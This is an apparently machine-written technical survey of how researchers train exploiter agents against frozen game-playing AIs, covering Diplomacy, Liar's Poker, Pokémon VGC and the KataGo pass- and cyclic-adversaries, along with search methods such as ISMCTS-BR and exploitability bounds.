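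*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes two agents for this game. The blueprint is a network trained to imitate people using 46,148 online games. SearchBot takes the actions to which the blueprint assigns the highest probability for each player and computes an approximate equilibrium among them for the current turn, assuming that everyone will follow the blueprint afterwards. SearchBot ranked 17th of 901 players on a popular Diplomacy website.

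Gray and colleagues measured exploitability in a seven-player game by giving six seats to copies of the frozen agent and the seventh to an exploiter. They define exploitability as the average gain from switching to a best response while the other six players keep the agent's policy, so an exploiter's score minus 14.3 percent is a lower bound. Even zero exploitability would not guarantee the agent any particular score against other opponents.

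The exploiter started with a copy of the frozen agent's weights, so the two were evenly matched at first and the exploiter had some successes to learn from. Gray and colleagues trained it with IMPALA, an actor-critic method in which many processes play games in parallel using slightly outdated copies of the exploiter, and a central learner corrects for the delay.

The number of possible actions made training difficult. A unit has 26 legal orders on average, so a player with ten units has about 10¹⁴ combinations to choose from. The network picks orders one unit at a time, and the probability of the whole action is the product of the probabilities along the way. Training became unstable when the exploiter settled on too few actions. The standard remedy is a bonus for entropy, H, which measures how widely a policy spreads its choices. An exact calculation would need the probability of every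 action, so Gray and colleagues estimated the gradient from the actions the exploiter actually played:

∇H = −E[(1 + log π(a)) · ∇ log π(a)]

In effect, the exploiter earns a larger bonus for less probable actions. The estimate is correct on average, and the researchers found it critical for stable training. Adding up the entropies of the separate orders had not worked well, probably because the orders in a good action depend strongly on each other.

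The exploiter scored at least 54 percent against the blueprint. SearchBot was too slow to train an exploiter against directly. Even with its fastest settings it usually needed at least a minute per turn, so one copy would have taken almost two years to play a million turns. Gray and colleagues instead recorded games that SearchBot played against itself and trained a network, SearchBot-clone, to predict its moves. SearchBot-clone needs only one pass through the network per turn. An exploiter trained against it scored at least 42 percent.

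The 42 percent score means that the clone's exploitability is at least 27.7 percentage points, but it gives no bound for SearchBot. Gray and colleagues argue that SearchBot is almost certainly less exploitable than its clone, and they treat 42 percent as a likely upper limit on what a similar exploiter would have scored against SearchBot.

Their argument is plausible, since the clone is a weaker player and cannot search for a reply to an unexpected threat. But SearchBot may have weaknesses that the clone lacks. Gray and colleagues report that in some endgames it considers no action that would prevent a loss. An exploiter trained against SearchBot might learn to steer games towards such endgames, but one trained against the clone would learn this only if the clone made the same mistake.

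Even a clone that closely imitates SearchBot can produce different results. Suppose the two would choose differently in only 1 percent of decisions, and six copies make 120 decisions in a game. The probability of at least one difference is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70 percent, and a single different move can change the result. The clone also learned from games among copies of SearchBot, while training pushes the exploiter towards positions where the clone plays badly. Those positions may never have come up in the clone's training games, and SearchBot might play them quite differently.

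To get a valid bound for SearchBot, a researcher would have to play the clone-trained exploiter against SearchBot itself. This takes far fewer games than training does, so SearchBot's slowness is less of an obstacle.

Only human players tried to exploit SearchBot itself. Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, played 35 games against six copies of each agent. They averaged 22.5 percent against the blueprint and 5.7 percent against SearchBot. Search evidently made the agent harder for them to beat, but their results are weak evidence about its worst case. The learned exploiter scored more than twice as much against the blueprint as they did.

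The best possible exploiter may score well above 54 percent against the blueprint. Gray and colleagues also built BRBot, which looks one turn ahead and picks the best reply it can find to the blueprint, and it scored 69.3 percent. The two scores are not exactly comparable, because BRBot faced a less random version of the blueprint. The researchers had chosen the more random version for the learned exploiter because it was the least exploitable.

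### Training against the searching agent itself

A year later, *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2021) made the training loop fast enough that it no longer needed a clone. Its main exploitability test used France vs. Austria, a two-player zero-sum version of Diplomacy on the same map. The frozen agent, DORA, learned this game without any human data. Before each move, one network proposes candidate actions, another estimates the value of the resulting positions, and DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among the candidates. In 26 games against five of the version's top players, DORA averaged 78 percent after a correction for luck.

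Bakhtin and colleagues trained two main kinds of exploiter against DORA. The first used the same actor-critic method as the earlier Diplomacy exploiters and treated DORA as a black box. The second started from DORA's networks and continued DORA's training, except that on each turn the program first computed DORA's policy, held it fixed, and optimised only the exploiter's side. The calculation therefore approximated a best response instead of an equilibrium. They also tested a version of the second method in which the network that proposes actions stayed fixed and only the value network learned.

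They ran some of these tests against a stronger version of DORA too, which searches for additional candidate actions during play. The exploiters' win rates were:

| Exploiter | Against DORA | Against DORA with extra search |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box actor-critic | 77.0% | not run, because of the cost |
| DORA's modified training method | 90.5% | 85.8% |
| Modified method, value network only | 65.7% | 60.5% |

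If the games were split evenly between the two countries, the formula 2p − 1 gives bounds of 0.54 for the black-box exploiter and 0.81 for the modified method. A team with only the black-box exploiter would have reported 0.54, and the standard error of 0.6 percentage points on its win rate would have made the result look precise. But that error reflects only luck in the test games, so the team could not have learned from it that a better exploiter would raise the bound to 0.81.

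The size of the action space probably explains much of the difference. Many orders in Diplomacy do nothing unless they fit exactly with other orders, so an exploiter may gain nothing from finding half of a good combination. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a position in which France looked strong but Austria had exactly two actions that would dislodge a crucial French army. Random sampling would find one of them roughly once in a million tries. DORA's training method instead starts with actions that already look good, changes the orders of neighbouring units together, and tests the results with the value network. The low score of the version with fixed proposals suggests that learning to propose new actions was essential.

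The second exploiter also had more access than the first. It uses the rules to look one turn ahead, so it is not model-free, and it needs DORA's move probabilities as well as the moves DORA plays. The lower bound is still valid with this access, provided that the exploiter cannot predict DORA's random choices. DORA's policy calculation is also partly random and can produce a different policy each time. In the tests, the exploiter averaged three runs of the calculation, and DORA chose its move from a fourth, independent run.

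DORA thus lost nine games in ten to an opponent trained against it, although it plays better than the best humans. Bakhtin and colleagues did not find this surprising. When players move simultaneously, an agent has to balance the probabilities of its actions carefully to avoid being exploited. An exploiter facing a fixed policy does not have to do this, so its task is much easier.

### Recent exploiters in Liar's Poker and Pokémon

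More recent agents have also lost to fairly simple exploiters. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called Solly to play Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. Each player holds a few private digits, and players take turns bidding on how many times a digit appears across all hands. When everyone else challenges a bid, the bidder can make one higher bid or have the digits counted. The bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid is correct and loses one unit to each if it is wrong. In the main version, each player holds three digits between 1 and 3.

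Each seat had its own exploiter, a DQN agent with three layers of 64 units trained for a million steps. In the two-player game, the exploiter won 12 dollars per 100 hands at a stake of one dollar, with a standard error of 3 dollars over 1,000 hands. Elite human players won 4 dollars per 100 hands in a sample of 100, with a standard error of 10 dollars, so their result is compatible with no advantage. The exploiter had found a weakness, but the human sample was too small to show whether the players had found it too.

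Dewey and colleagues also tested a three-player version, with one exploiter against two copies of Solly. The exploiter averaged about 0.25 units per round, where winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2. Exploiters had averaged about 1 against a version of Solly from the start of training. The researchers describe the result as a lower bound. Making the hidden layers four times larger did not raise the exploiter's average, so network size is probably not what limited it, but a different algorithm or better exploration might still find a stronger exploiter.

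Exploiters did far better in Angliss, Cui and colleagues' *VGC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark based on the official Pokémon Video Game Championships. Each player brings a team of six creatures, picks four for the battle and commands two at a time. Both players choose moves simultaneously, and many moves have random effects. The researchers had trained agents on sets of 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams, and they trained exploiters against the highest-rated agent for each set size.

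An exploiter with random initial weights can lose to a strong agent so often that it has hardly any wins to learn from. Angliss and colleagues therefore started from a network that imitates human players. This network had won only 4 of 100 games against the agent in the one-team setting. After training for 3 million steps, the exploiters won about 100 percent of their games against all four agents.

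With one team, both players use the same creatures, so the game is even and a win rate near 100 percent gives a lower bound close to the maximum of 1. A better exploiter could raise that bound only slightly. The results for the other three agents are harder to interpret because the benchmark's measure is the highest win rate over pairings of teams, and in some pairings the exploiter may have had the better team.

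Only the agent trained on one team played against people. It won all five games against an intermediate player and two of five against an advanced player. It also won some games against an expert who had qualified for the World Championships. But strong players noticed that it played much worse in certain situations, and after enough games they could adapt and beat it.

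## Adding tree search to the exploiter

Most of the exploiters in the last section chose their moves directly from a trained network. The one that beat DORA most often also looked a turn ahead, using the rules of the game and DORA's move probabilities. Tree search extends this idea by simulating hundreds of possible continuations before each move, using the frozen agent's own policy to choose its replies. Two methods of this kind produced the Go exploiters mentioned earlier: ISMCTS-BR, which *Approximate Exploitability* introduced, and Adversarial MCTS, which Wang and colleagues developed to attack KataGo.

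### Searching when the opponent is known

At the searching player's turns, each simulation in a Monte Carlo tree search takes the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · p(c) · √N / (1 + n(c))

This selection rule is called PUCT. V(c) is the average result of earlier simulations that went through move c, and p(c) is the probability the network gives to c. n(c) is the number of times the search has tried c, N is the total for all moves in the position, and α sets how much the search explores. Suppose α is 1 and N is 100. A move with an average of 0.2, a probability of 0.6 and 80 visits scores about 0.27. A move with an average of 0.1, a probability of 0.4 and 20 visits scores about 0.29. The next simulation tries the second move because its low visit count outweighs its lower average and probability.

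Ordinary tree search uses the same rule for the opponent's moves with the signs reversed, so it increasingly simulates the replies that look worst for the searching player. This makes sense in self-play, where the opponent has the same network, but against a frozen agent it ignores the agent's known behavior. Suppose the exploiter can set a trap that wins if the agent falls for it, which happens nine times in ten, and loses otherwise. An ordinary search would find the correct reply and value the trap at close to −1, but against this agent the trap is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

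An exploiter's search therefore samples the agent's moves from the agent's policy, as it would sample dice rolls, and applies PUCT only on the exploiter's turns. In a game without hidden information, the averages V(c) approach each move's true value against this agent, and with enough simulations the search finds a best response.

### Sampling the hidden cards

In poker the exploiter doesn't know the agent's cards, so each simulation has to start from a guess. The guesses should follow the posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible hidden state after taking into account what the agent has done so far. For a history h in the exploiter's information state s, Bayes' rule gives

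Pr(h | s) = d(h) · π₁(h) / Σ over h′ in s of d(h′) · π₁(h′)

Here d(h) is the probability of the deals in h, and π₁(h) is the probability that the agent would have taken all its actions in h. The formula omits the probabilities of the exploiter's own past choices because they are the same for every history in s.

Kuhn poker, a game with only a jack, a queen and a king, shows why this matters. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card. A player may bet one more chip, and the other must then fold or call. After a call, the higher card wins. Suppose the exploiter holds the queen and faces a bet from an agent that never bluffs. The agent's card could be the jack or the king, and a search that samples them equally often values a call at

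½ · 2 + ½ · (−2) = 0

Folding loses the chip already in the pot, so its value is −1, and the exploiter calls. But an agent that never bluffs doesn't bet a jack, so it must have the king. The true value of calling is −2, and the exploiter should fold. If the agent moves first and always bets its kings, this situation comes up in one hand in six, and the exploiter loses one more chip by calling than it would by folding. The average extra loss is 1/6 of a chip per hand, three times the 1/18 of a chip that the second player wins when both sides play perfectly.

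The right decision depends on how often the agent bluffs. If it bets every king and a fraction q of its jacks, the probability that it has the jack after a bet is q/(1 + q), and a call is worth

−2(1 − q)/(1 + q)

Calling beats folding only when q is above one third. Uniform sampling gives the correct value only when q is 1, since the agent's bet then reveals nothing about its card.

Searching from the agent's actual card would be worse than guessing, because the exploiter would no longer be a legal player. If q is one half, the best legal choice is to call, which is worth −2/3. An exploiter that could see the card would fold against the king and call against the jack, for an average of 0. The preprint of *Approximate Exploitability* rules out searching from the true state for this reason.

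The search needs the posterior over the agent's card only at its starting point. After that, the agent's simulated moves depend on the card drawn for it, so the simulations that reach a later position already have the right mix of cards. When the exploiter holds the queen and moves first, the agent is equally likely to hold the jack or the king. If the exploiter checks, the simulated agent bets only with the king, so it holds the king in every simulation that reaches the bet.

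### ISMCTS-BR step by step

Earlier researchers had already adapted tree search to hidden information, in a method called information set Monte Carlo tree search. It did not draw hidden states from the posterior. According to *Approximate Exploitability*, it could beat basic agents but would not converge to a best response even with unlimited simulations. ISMCTS-BR, where BR stands for best response, adds the exact posterior. To choose a move at an information state, it proceeds as follows:

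1. Draw a hidden state from the posterior.
2. Play forward from there. At the exploiter's turns, choose moves by PUCT. At the agent's turns, draw moves from the agent's policy. Chance events follow the rules of the game.
3. If the game ends, take the payoff. If the simulation reaches an information state that is not yet in the tree, add it and take the network's estimate of its value.
4. Use this result to update the averages and visit counts of the exploiter's moves along the path.
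5. After a fixed number of simulations, turn the visit counts at the starting point into probabilities and choose a move.

The search stores averages and counts for each information state, so simulations with different hidden cards share them. In Kuhn poker, an exploiter holding the queen and facing a bet uses the same numbers whatever card the agent holds in a simulation, so it can't plan to call against a jack and fold against a king.

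The exploiter learns by playing complete games against the frozen agent. For each information state, its network outputs a probability p(a) for every action and an estimate v of the final payoff. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ over a of m(a) · log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term compares the estimate with the actual payoff z. The second compares the network's probabilities with m(a), the share of simulations in which the search chose action a. If the search called in 600 of 800 simulations and folded in the rest, this term is smallest when the network also gives calling a probability of 0.75. The last term keeps the weights small, which helps the network generalise. A search usually plays better than the network that guides it, so imitating the search improves the network, and the better network then guides the next search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for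 chess, shogi and Go, trains in the same way, but through self-play.

This training takes a lot of computation. Timbers and colleagues used about 128 specialised AI chips to play the games for each experiment and four more to train the network, although they trained for only an eighth as many steps as the original AlphaZero. When they tuned the method on games with hidden information, the number of simulations had a very large effect, while the network's architecture and the exploration constant hardly mattered. For small games, an exact calculation is much faster. The preprint of *Approximate Exploitability* reports that computing an exact best response in Leduc hold'em takes 30 microseconds, compared with 150 seconds for the learned one.

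### Mistakes beyond the end of the search

ISMCTS-BR grew out of local best response, which also tracks the probabilities of the agent's possible hands. Local best response looks one action ahead, then assumes that the players will check or call until the end of the hand. This assumption is correct against an agent that always calls, but can be badly wrong against others. ISMCTS-BR looks further ahead and replaces the assumption with an estimate from a neural network. The network was trained on games against the frozen agent, so its estimate includes the value of exploiting the agent's later mistakes.

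Many other search methods assume good play beyond the depth they search. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) illustrates the drawback with a tiny version of Battleships. Each player hides a one-square ship on a two-by-two board, and the opponent always shoots at the top-left square last, so placing the ship there wins every game. CDBR, an earlier method that assumes optimal play beyond its search depth, scored only 0.25, the value of the game under perfect play, when it looked one or two opponent moves ahead. It found the winning placement only when it looked three moves ahead.

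Milec and colleagues instead estimate the value of each final position by playing out a small set of strategies for the exploiter against the opponent's actual policy. Their method won every game, even when it looked only one move ahead. They also tested both methods in Leduc hold'em, against an opponent that only checks or folds in the first betting round and only bets or calls in the second. Their method won 2.3 chips per hand on average and CDBR won 1. The difference was much smaller against a thousand randomly generated opponents (2.54 versus 2.48). Their method's advantage is largest when the opponent's mistakes come late in the game.

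An exact lookahead also takes less computation when the opponent's policy is known to the end of the game. It needs only one backward pass through the lookahead tree, whereas equilibrium methods need many iterations. The search can also start from only the states that are possible given the exploiter's own cards, while CDBR has to consider every combination of both players' cards. Before any public cards appear in Texas hold'em, this leaves 1,225 possible opponent hands instead of about 1.6 million pairs of hands.

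The drawback is that the exploiter can only choose from the strategies in the set when it estimates what happens beyond the lookahead. A learned value network doesn't have this restriction, but it needs a long training run for each new opponent. Milec and colleagues rule out ISMCTS-BR because this training would prevent them from responding to new opponents in real time. A researcher testing a single frozen agent usually has time for the training.

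### Victim-play

Wang and colleagues built their exploiters by modifying KataGo's training program. In self-play, both sides' moves become training data because the same network chose them. In the modified version, which they call victim-play, the exploiter played against a frozen KataGo and trained only on data from its own turns. Training on KataGo's turns as well would have taught the exploiter to imitate KataGo, when the aim was to beat it.

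The exploiter had no access to KataGo's weights, so its network started from random values. Wang and colleagues also hoped a random start would encourage it to look for weaknesses, whereas a copy of KataGo might have become a stronger Go player instead. A random network wins almost no games against KataGo, but KataGo's training program also trains the network to predict other things, such as which player will own each point on the board, and it can learn to do this even from lost games. Training against a curriculum of weaker KataGo versions also helped.

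These exploiters use Adversarial MCTS, which passes through positions where KataGo is to move but leaves them out of its averages and visit counts unless the game ends there. The exploiter's network never trains on such positions during victim-play, so its estimates for them would be unreliable.

The search still has to query KataGo's network to find out what KataGo would play. Evaluating a position with the exploiter's much smaller network takes about a forty-eighth of the computation that KataGo's strongest network needs, so most of the computation in the exploiter's search probably goes to simulating KataGo.

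### When the frozen agent searches too

A network without search gives its move probabilities in one query. If the agent searches before each move, getting its probabilities takes a whole search, and the exploiter needs them at hundreds of positions for every move it makes. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of handling this:

| Version of Adversarial MCTS | How it models the agent's moves | Cost |
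|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S (sample) | Uses the agent's network without search | One query per agent position |
| A-MCTS-S++ | Does the same, but averages over rotated and reflected boards, as KataGo does | Up to eight queries per agent position |
| A-MCTS-R (recursive) | Runs the agent's search at every agent position | Multiplied by the agent's number of visits |

An exploiter running A-MCTS-R with 600 visits of its own against an agent that uses 4,096 would need about 2.5 million visits to choose a single move. Even then it could not predict KataGo's exact move, because KataGo's search is partly random. Timbers and colleagues made the same simplification as A-MCTS-S. Their exploiter searched using AlphaZero's network alone, but played against AlphaZero with 800 simulations per move.

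This simplification can make traps look better than they are. Suppose the agent's network alone would fall for a trap nine times in ten, but the full agent with search would fall for it only once in ten. The exploiter's search then values the trap at 0.8 when its true value is −0.8. If a simulation stops before the trap, the value network can correct the error because it was trained on games against the searching agent. If the simulation continues through the trap, its result reflects how the network would play without search.

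Wang and colleagues found mistakes of this kind in games their exploiter lost. In some, the exploiter could have captured a decisive group of stones but played elsewhere, apparently because its model of KataGo would not have defended the group. The real KataGo defended it. A-MCTS-R found the capture in such positions.

How much the better model helps depends on how the exploiter was trained. Wang and colleagues' first exploiter, which wins by getting KataGo to pass too early, was trained only against KataGo without search. When KataGo used eight visits, this exploiter won 15 percent of games with A-MCTS-S and 88 percent with A-MCTS-R. Giving A-MCTS-S more visits did not help. But when KataGo used 16 visits, even A-MCTS-R won only 8 percent.

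Their later exploiter trained against versions of KataGo that used more and more search. An early version of this exploiter still did better with A-MCTS-R than with A-MCTS-S. The final version won so often with A-MCTS-S that A-MCTS-R brought no improvement against KataGo with up to 128 visits, and tests at higher visit counts took too much compute. By training against an opponent that searches, the network may therefore have learned much of what A-MCTS-S leaves out with its simpler model of its opponent.

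A partial simulation may be a good compromise. Wang and colleagues looked at 50 games against KataGo with a million visits per move. The exploiter lost nine, and a Go expert found that in five of those it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. The researchers returned to those five positions and had the exploiter simulate KataGo with different amounts of search. Simulating ten visits was enough to find the right move in two positions, and 100 was enough in a third, while the other two needed 10,000 and 100,000. Simulating 100 visits takes the exploiter about 60,000 visits per move, far fewer than the million KataGo was using.

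The low-compute model had already failed in these five positions, so they don't show how often a better model would change the result of a game. In full games against KataGo with 8,192 visits, a weaker version of the exploiter tended to win more often as the amount of simulated search increased, but the trend was uneven and each setting had only 48 games.

Wang and colleagues also propose an untested version, A-MCTS-VM, which would fine-tune a copy of KataGo's network to predict the moves KataGo chooses with search when playing the exploiter. It would need no more computation per move than A-MCTS-S. It would also avoid a weakness of the Diplomacy clone in the last section, which had learned only from games that SearchBot played against itself. But the exploiter's developers would need access to KataGo's weights. They could start from a random network instead, but would then need much more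 data. Imitating agents in simulated robotics had taken tens of millions of time steps, and Wang and colleagues expect Go to need more.

### Access to the agent and the size of the belief

Both methods need the agent's move probabilities in any position the search may reach. ISMCTS-BR must also list every possible hidden state and compute how likely the agent's past actions would have been in each. In chess and Go there is only one state to consider. In two-player Texas hold'em the agent could have at most 1,225 possible hands. If each player held 13 cards from a full deck, the agent could have any of about 8.1 billion hands, and computing the posterior would mean running its network for each one.

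If an agent returns a move but not its probabilities, *Approximate Exploitability* suggests querying it repeatedly in the same position or training a network to imitate it. Imitation also helps when the agent is slow. Errors in the estimated probabilities don't invalidate the lower bound, but they can make the exploiter play worse. Suppose the agent in Kuhn poker always bets its kings and bluffs with 40 percent of its jacks, so that calling with the queen is correct. If the exploiter estimates the bluffing rate from 20 queries, the sample will contain six bluffs or fewer about a quarter of the time. The estimate will then be below the break-even rate of one third, and the exploiter will wrongly fold.

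When there are too many hidden states to list, a network can learn to sample them. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, Generative Best Response (GenBR). During training, the program records each of the exploiter's information states with the true hidden state, and a third network learns to predict the hidden state from the information state. During search, the exploiter sees only its own information state and draws hidden states from this network.

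GenBR can also handle an opponent that picks one of several policies at the start of a game and keeps to it. Each simulation samples a hidden state and then a policy, with probabilities updated from the opponent's actions using Bayes' rule. DREAM, the poker agent from the last section, is this kind of opponent because it chooses one of its saved networks for each hand. An exploiter searching against DREAM would need to infer the network as well as the cards.

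Li, Lanctot and colleagues tested the method in Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game that is not zero-sum. Two players divide a set of books, hats and basketballs, and neither knows how much the other values each kind of item. The researchers trained exploiters against three fixed opponents and compared several ways of sampling the other player's values. Using the true values or sampling from the exact posterior worked best. The learned network started out about as good as uniform sampling and came close to the exact posterior as it was trained on more data. Against the strongest opponent, a plain DQN exploiter without search still did worse than even search with uniform sampling after 20,000 games.

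These results show that a learned sampler can match the exact posterior in a game where researchers can still calculate it. They do not cover games with too many hidden states to list, where a learned sampler is needed.

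## What search-based exploiters found in Go agents

*Approximate Exploitability* tested ISMCTS-BR on two Go agents trained like AlphaZero. The agents differed only in how their networks learned to evaluate positions. One network learned to predict the game's final result, as AlphaZero's did, while the other learned to predict its own evaluation 25 steps later, a form of temporal-difference learning.

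The temporal-difference agent won about 77 percent of its games against the other agent, a lead of 207 Elo points, but it lost more often to exploiters. With both agents running 800 simulations per move, ISMCTS-BR won roughly 40 percent of its games against the temporal-difference agent and 20 percent against the other. Neither rate gives a positive lower bound on exploitability, but a developer who kept the winner of the match would have kept the agent that did worse against an exploiter.

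The exploiter won far more often after training on a curriculum. It first trained against an agent that ran one simulation per move, then continued training the same network against the agent at 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800 simulations. With one simulation, the agent plays almost exactly as the exploiter's search assumes, so early wins should be easier.

The paper reports a win rate of "around 90%" but doesn't state how many simulations the agent was running. Wang and colleagues, citing the same graph, give 90 percent against the agent without search and 65 percent against the agent with 800 simulations. The two accounts agree if "around 90%" describes the start of the curriculum. In that case, 65 percent is the right figure for the agent at full strength, and the lower bound on its exploitability is 0.3, not 0.8. Even 65 percent is well above what the exploiters had reached without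 a curriculum, so their earlier low win rates were largely due to how they had trained.

It is unclear how good this agent was by human standards, because it is proprietary and had never played a person or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated its rating through chains of results against other programs and got figures from 3174 to 3813, when the best human player was rated 3845. KataGo's strength is clearer. They estimate that the KataGo network they attacked plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human with more than about 128 visits per move. They put its rating at around 4500 with 512 visits.

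### The pass-adversary

Wang and colleagues' first exploiter, which they named the pass-adversary, takes advantage of how Go games end. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player may pass instead, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the computer rules in these matches, players score their own stones plus any empty area that touches only their stones, so an empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player. Stones that cannot avoid capture stay on the board unless they lie in territory the opponent could hold even by passing every turn.

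The exploiter secures one corner and scatters stones across the rest of the board. Most of these stones are doomed, and KataGo appears to have an enormous lead. KataGo then passes, and the exploiter ends the game by passing too. The exploiter scores its corner, but KataGo's much larger areas score nothing because the exploiter's stones are still inside them. KataGo could have won by playing on and capturing those stones.

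In a sample of 250 games, KataGo without search passed and lost in 247. After its last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent. On average, the network predicted a win by 135 points when KataGo was about to lose by 86. The exploiter's own network estimated the exploiter's chance of winning at 98.6 percent, which was almost exactly right, so neural networks can learn to judge these positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's network had not learned to do so because such games look nothing like the ones it plays against itself.

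Training the exploiter took about 0.13 percent as much computation as training KataGo. It took 20.4 days on a single V100 graphics processor, while KataGo's training took at least 15,881 such days. The exploiter trained against six saved versions of KataGo without search, starting with one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. It moved on to the next version whenever it won more than half its games, and by the end it won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest version.

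Much simpler attacks also had some success. A script that placed stones at random around the edge of the board won 45 percent of its games as White against KataGo without search. Most of these wins depended on White's extra points, and the script almost never won as Black. The pass-adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

KataGo's losses are real under the rules it was playing by, though they imply little about Go between people. A Go player might object that KataGo had really won these games and was only passing as a polite human would. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off every option that makes KataGo play in a more human way. The network also receives the rules as an input, and it had trained on these rules at least as often as on any others.

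An AlphaZero-style agent had the same flaw as KataGo. The exploiter in the preprint of *Approximate Exploitability* also won through computer scoring, against this agent, which passed in lost positions. The agent's policy network gave passing such a low probability that the search barely explored it until the end of the game, and then the value network rated the pass as a certain win. In one case further search lowered the estimate to 0.23, on a scale where 1 is a win, but the pass had already collected so many visits that the agent chose it anyway.

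To prevent early passing, Wang and colleagues let KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves lay in its own completely secure territory. The pass-adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly, as the defended version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither used search. But it created a new weakness. In some standoffs, whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass, which the defended KataGo couldn't do. Another exploiter, which started from an early KataGo network, learned to set up these standoffs. It beat the defended version but lost to the original.

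### The cyclic-adversary

The exploiter that the team trained against the defended KataGo, the cyclic-adversary, wins by capturing stones. In Go, stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. The attack usually goes like this:

1. The exploiter places a small cluster of stones in one part of the board, where they look dead.
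2. KataGo surrounds the cluster, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The exploiter slowly surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. The exploiter fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, which usually decides the game.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, analyzed a typical game in which KataGo used 1,600 visits. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90 percent before the tenth move. The exploiter began building its cluster at move 20 and started to surround the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. In most games, KataGo's estimate stays above 99 percent until very late, and it often collapses only one move before the capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the estimate can stay high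 for many moves after the game is beyond saving.

This exploiter trained through a curriculum of 28 stages. It first played a very early KataGo network without search and worked up to the strongest one. The curriculum then increased that network's search from 2 visits per move to 131,072, mostly by doubling it. In these later stages, the exploiter had to win 75 percent of its games before moving on.

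Training the exploiter took 2,223 processor-days, or 14 percent of KataGo's total, but only about a million games, which is less than 2 percent of KataGo's. Most of the computation went to KataGo's own search in the late stages. A version of the exploiter trained with 7.6 percent of KataGo's computation already won 94 percent of its games against the defended KataGo with 4,096 visits.

After 220 million training steps, the exploiter was capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not rings. This beat KataGo without search but almost never beat it with 4,096 visits. Rings became the usual method at around 270 million steps. The exploiter began to beat KataGo with search consistently only towards the end of training, at around 500 million steps, when it had learned to build traps that close many moves before the capture. The finished exploiter wins only on boards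 of at least 12×12, the sizes on which it builds rings.

### Evidence that the exploit is a blind spot

The cyclic-adversary loses to weak players, so it did not beat KataGo by becoming better at Go in general. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points playing Black and by 65.5 playing White. The team also put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and settled at a rank of about 17 kyu, the level of a novice. In these games its search modeled opponents as KataGo, so it may have won less often than it could have. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human players would have helped much, because their exploiters often fail even against other versions of KataGo.

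The cyclic-adversary does badly against the early network from the first stage of its curriculum, though that network is far weaker than the final KataGo. Pelrine studied games in which an earlier version of the exploiter had the same problem. The early network played many unnecessary defensive moves, as beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group under attack. Similarly, the pass-adversary's win rate against the network from the start of its curriculum fell to around 22 percent as it trained against the strongest network.

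David Wu, who created KataGo, has proposed an explanation for the blind spot. KataGo's network passes information between neighbouring points, layer by layer. When it adds up the liberties of a group that forms a ring, it may fail to detect that it has returned to its starting point, and so count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. In a comment on the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu estimated that this simple counting works in more than 99.9 percent of cases, so training rarely includes positions that would lead the network to a better method. He was over 70 percent confident that this was broadly right.

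Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring itself causes the error. They took positions with a ring and broke it by changing one or two stones that didn't affect who was winning or the best next move. Many KataGo networks' evaluations still changed dramatically. Inside KataGo's network, the difference was clearest in two or three of the 256 channels of layer 26. A similar change to a position where the ring was already broken hardly affected those channels. This is fairly strong evidence linking the mistake to rings, but it doesn't confirm that the network is counting liberties twice.

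People can use the attack too. Pelrine learned it from the exploiter's game records and played it without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the same Go server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving it nine free moves at the start, an advantage with which a professional would practically never lose to anyone. He then beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, with 100,000 visits each, a level that normally beats even top professionals. His results show that the exploit is a general plan and doesn't depend on a memorised sequence of moves, but they don't show that a novice could use it, because Pelrine is a much better player than the exploiter.

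Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat several more programs. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable.

The trained exploiter won far less often against programs it had not trained on. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 percent). Its search was still predicting KataGo's moves, so it repeatedly mispredicted these programs' replies. These win rates give no positive lower bound on exploitability, but a player of novice strength would normally win no games against either program. The human wins are better evidence that other programs share the flaw, because a person can adjust the plan to the opponent.

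### What more search changes

A little search was enough to stop the pass-adversary, which almost never won once KataGo used 32 visits per move. The cyclic-adversary kept winning against far more. These are its results with 600 visits per move of its own:

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Exploiter's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | On | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | On | 95.7% | 1,052 |
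| 4,096 | Off | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | Off | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | Off | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, the exploiter did at least as well with the passing rule switched off, so it did not rely on the weakness the rule created.

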